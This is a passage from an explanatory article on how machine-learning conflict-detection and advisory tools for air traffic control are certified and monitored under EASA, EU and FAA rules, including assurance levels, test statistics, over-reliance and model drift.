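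EASA's comparison of the two scales puts SWAL 2 alongside level C, so the limit for supervised learning is stricter in air traffic software than in aircraft.

Engineers can sometimes give a component a less demanding assurance level because an independent component would catch its failures. For now, EASA does not allow this for learned components. If a missed conflict is serious enough to require SWAL 2, the supplier cannot lower a learned detector to SWAL 3 by adding a backup, and would have to use ordinary code for that function.

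The proposed third issue of the concept paper may relax this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one, with an EASA board judging each case. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set floor. If it applied to the conflict detector, the required level would drop from SWAL 2 to SWAL 3, which is within the 2024 limit. The post does not mention whether that limit stays, so an applicant should plan to meet it and ask EASA.

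### The evidence, in order

The evidence starts with the *operational domain* in the concept of operations. For the conflict tool, this might be one en-route sector with up to 20 aircraft in calm weather. The developer then sets narrower limits for the learned component, such as the aircraft types and wind speeds it can handle, and the software has to detect inputs outside those limits. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for. For example, a tool designed for cruising traffic might give poor forecasts for aircraft in a holding pattern.

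Next, the *data* has to cover that domain. EASA expects separate sets for training the model, adjusting it during development and testing the final version. This separation is easy to get wrong with air traffic data. If radar reports from one flight appear in both the training and test sets, the model will have trained on most of the trajectory it is tested on, and its test score will be too high.

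*Model tests* measure accuracy on the test set. EASA also looks for stability, meaning that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output, and for robustness in adverse conditions. The developer repeats the main tests on the version that will run in the control room, because that version may store its numbers less precisely or use different hardware, and either can change a forecast.

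The *safety assessment* begins early but depends on results from the later steps. Suppose the tool fails to highlight 2% of true conflicts. If controllers find 80% of those by scanning the screen, 0.4% of all conflicts are missed. If controllers rely on the highlighting and find only 40%, 1.2% are missed. The developer can't tell which figure is more realistic without watching controllers use the tool.

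If the developer cannot fully explain or verify the model, EASA allows extra safeguards, such as software that monitors the model's outputs and switches to a conventional backup. These safeguards can make up for gaps in the evidence about the model, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

*Simulations with controllers* provide the missing numbers. They should use licensed controllers, realistic workloads and unexpected errors. One of EASA's objectives is for the system to bear "no risk of creating over-reliance". No developer could prove that, but a simulation can measure how many errors controllers miss.

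In *trials beside live operations*, the tool receives real traffic data while controllers work without seeing its output. These "shadow" trials can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as late radar reports or unusual routes. They can't test for over-reliance, because controllers don't see the tool's output. Some forecasts also can't be checked. If the tool predicts that two aircraft will pass 2.8 miles apart and the controller turns one of them, the trial can't show how close they would have come.

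### What 300 caught errors show

If the developer plants 300 wrong recommendations in the simulations and the controllers catch every one, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and each error is an independent test, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

| True miss rate | Chance of catching all 300 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Setting the chance of a perfect result equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. If the true miss rate were higher than that, a perfect result would happen less than one time in twenty. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives roughly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted errors, all caught. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

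This result applies only to the conditions of the test. The most important difference from real work is probably how often errors occur. To include 300 errors, the test needs only 1,500 recommendations if one in five is wrong, but controllers soon learn to expect errors at that rate. If 2 in 1,000 are wrong, which is more like a tool in service, the test needs about 150,000 recommendations, or 1,250 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

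The types of error matter too. Controllers who catch 300 descents into visible traffic may still miss a turn that looks safe because the wind estimate is wrong. If all 300 errors are wrong recommendations, the test doesn't cover conflicts the tool fails to detect.

The calculation also treats the 300 results as independent, but results from the same person are not. If ten controllers each catch all 30 of the errors they are given, then at 95% confidence, up to 26% of all controllers could still be people who would have missed at least one of the 30. Testing thirty controllers on ten errors each would be better, although the total is the same.

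### The rules in Europe

EASA's concept papers are guidance, but the rules for putting a tool into a European control room are binding. They are in Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers all providers of air traffic services and is not specific to AI. Under this regulation, installing the tool counts as a change to the provider's functional system. The provider has to assess whether the change is safe and notify its authority, which decides whether to review the change before the tool enters service.

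The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports the UK Civil Aviation Authority's view that the provider would validate and approve an AI assistant for en-route controllers under its existing safety management system. In the Authority's view, national authorities have no certification route specifically for tools that only forecast traffic complexity, and certification becomes more of a priority once a tool goes beyond advice.

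This is a reasonable way to set priorities when the advice concerns traffic hours ahead, but it would be a poor rule for a conflict detector, which can be critical even if it only gives advice. The same review also found that responsibility currently falls on the controller who makes the decision, and that the developer, the provider and the controllers had no formal understanding of how they would share it if the assistant contributed to an incident.

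EASA is drafting rules specific to AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that are meant to apply across aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 among the rules this work affects, along with those on controller licensing and the certification of air traffic equipment.

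The consultation on the first proposal has closed. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. A provider applying in December 2026 should therefore check for newer decisions. If there are none, it would work from Regulation 2017/373 and use the first proposal and the 2024 concept paper as guides to what EASA will probably want.

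The proposal also connects aviation to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk systems in products that certain other EU laws already regulate, including the main aviation regulation, 2018/1139. Instead, Article 108 amends that regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI systems that are "safety components". EASA's rulemaking is the next step, so these requirements should reach a control centre through aviation law and its aviation authority.

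The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, keeps this route and widens it by adding the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this change as a technical correction that leaves aviation's existing authorities in place. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls the aviation amendments minor.

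The Omnibus also has a new definition of a safety component, which could matter more for Level 1 tools. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The definition does not depend on who makes the decision, so a conflict detector qualifies on its purpose alone, even at Level 1A. A tool that only ranks routes by fuel use might be exempt as "performance optimisation", but the exemption does not apply if its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier would have difficulty claiming the exemption if the tool could rank an unsafe route first.

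### The United States

In the United States, the FAA both regulates aviation and runs most air traffic control, so an air traffic tool can go into service without an outside provider applying to a regulator. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance takes an incremental approach within existing aviation requirements. It mainly distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in operation, and it has no equivalent of EASA's numbered levels.

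That distinction is useful because evidence about a fixed model stays relevant for longer. But it does not separate tools that advise from tools that act, since both can use a fixed model. SMART shows that the American approach depends heavily on the FAA's own validation, since the agency could expand the tool nationwide before the planned validation period ended.

### Monitoring the tool in service

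EASA expects the applicant to decide before launch which data to record, what performance to aim for and how far it may fall before someone has to act. Setting these limits in advance makes it harder to excuse poor results later. The records should include what was on the controller's screen, because investigators can't judge a decision without knowing what the controller saw.

Suppose the conflict tool starts with these figures and changes over six months:

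| Measure | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 90% | 97% |
| Amended | 6% | 2% |
| Rejected | 4% | 1% |
| Median response time | 20 seconds | 6 seconds |

If the tool gives 1,000 recommendations a month, chance would typically move the acceptance rate by about one percentage point, so a rise of seven points is a real change. The tool could have improved, traffic could have become simpler, or controllers could have stopped checking. A second controller could find out which by reviewing a random sample of recommendations without time pressure. If the same share is wrong as in the first month, but controllers amend or reject fewer of the wrong ones, they are checking less carefully.

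Response times also need careful interpretation. A controller who has already planned the descent that the system recommends can sensibly accept it in two seconds. Quick acceptance is more worrying when the recommendation is unusual, or when three recommendations arrive together and the controller accepts them all within ten seconds.

Amendments can also show what is wrong with the tool. If controllers keep turning aircraft 5 degrees further than it suggests, its target separation is probably too small for them.

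The SafeTeam Consortium suggests tracking the number of controller interventions, the time taken to resolve conflicts and how often sectors become overloaded. These measures reflect the traffic more than the tool. Fewer interventions could mean that traffic is smoother or that controllers are missing conflicts, so a provider should read these measures alongside the number of times aircraft came too close to each other.

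None of these measures changes the AI level. If controllers stop checking, the tool stays at Level 1 under EASA's scheme, but the safety assessment may no longer be valid because it assumed they would catch a certain share of errors. The provider would have to restore the checking, make the tool more reliable or accept the increased risk.

The tool can also become less accurate even if its software doesn't change. This *drift* happens when real traffic starts to differ from the training data, for example because airlines introduce a new aircraft type. The UK authority's review found no way of monitoring drift in the en-route assistant, so its forecasts could have become less reliable without anyone noticing.

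One check is to compare current inputs with the training data, which can give a warning before any forecast goes wrong. Another is to compare forecasts with what the aircraft did, which would show, for example, whether predicted climb rates have become too high on average.

The second check has the same weakness as a shadow trial, because controllers intervene in the cases that matter most. If the provider keeps only the flights that controllers left alone, it will mostly test the forecasts for pairs of aircraft that looked safe. It can get some evidence from the other flights by comparing each forecast with the aircraft's path up to the intervention.

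### Changes that call for a new classification

An update that seems minor can move a tool out of Level 1. Other changes keep the tool at Level 1 but make some of the original evidence out of date.

| Change | AI level | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| One click now sends the chosen clearance | From 1B to 2A, if in doubt | How often controllers send a clearance by mistake |
| A suggestion takes effect if nobody replies | At least 2A | Whether controllers have time to refuse |
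| Managers require controllers to accept suggestions | No longer Level 1 | Who chooses, and who is responsible |
| Another program starts to act on the forecasts | The combined system needs its own level | Where a person approves each act |
| The developer retrains the model | No change | Model tests, and simulations if its errors look different |
| A second controller no longer scans for conflicts | No change | Safety assessment and assurance level |

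A supplier is more likely to present one-click sending as a convenience than any other change. The ranking and the model stay the same, and the controller still chooses. But the planted-error test measured whether controllers notice bad advice before they speak a clearance, not how often they click on the wrong line, so even a perfect score would not cover the new version. The supplier would also have to meet the objectives that EASA applies only from Level 2A upwards.

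The change in staffing is easier to overlook because nobody touches the software. If the second controller used to find most of the conflicts that the tool missed, removing that person makes each miss more dangerous. A detector that was acceptable at SWAL 3 might now need SWAL 2, which EASA does not yet accept for a learned component. The supplier would have no reason to know about the staffing change, but the provider should. Under European rules, a functional system includes people and procedures as well as equipment, so a new staffing pattern or a rule about accepting suggestions needs a safety assessment, just as a software update does.
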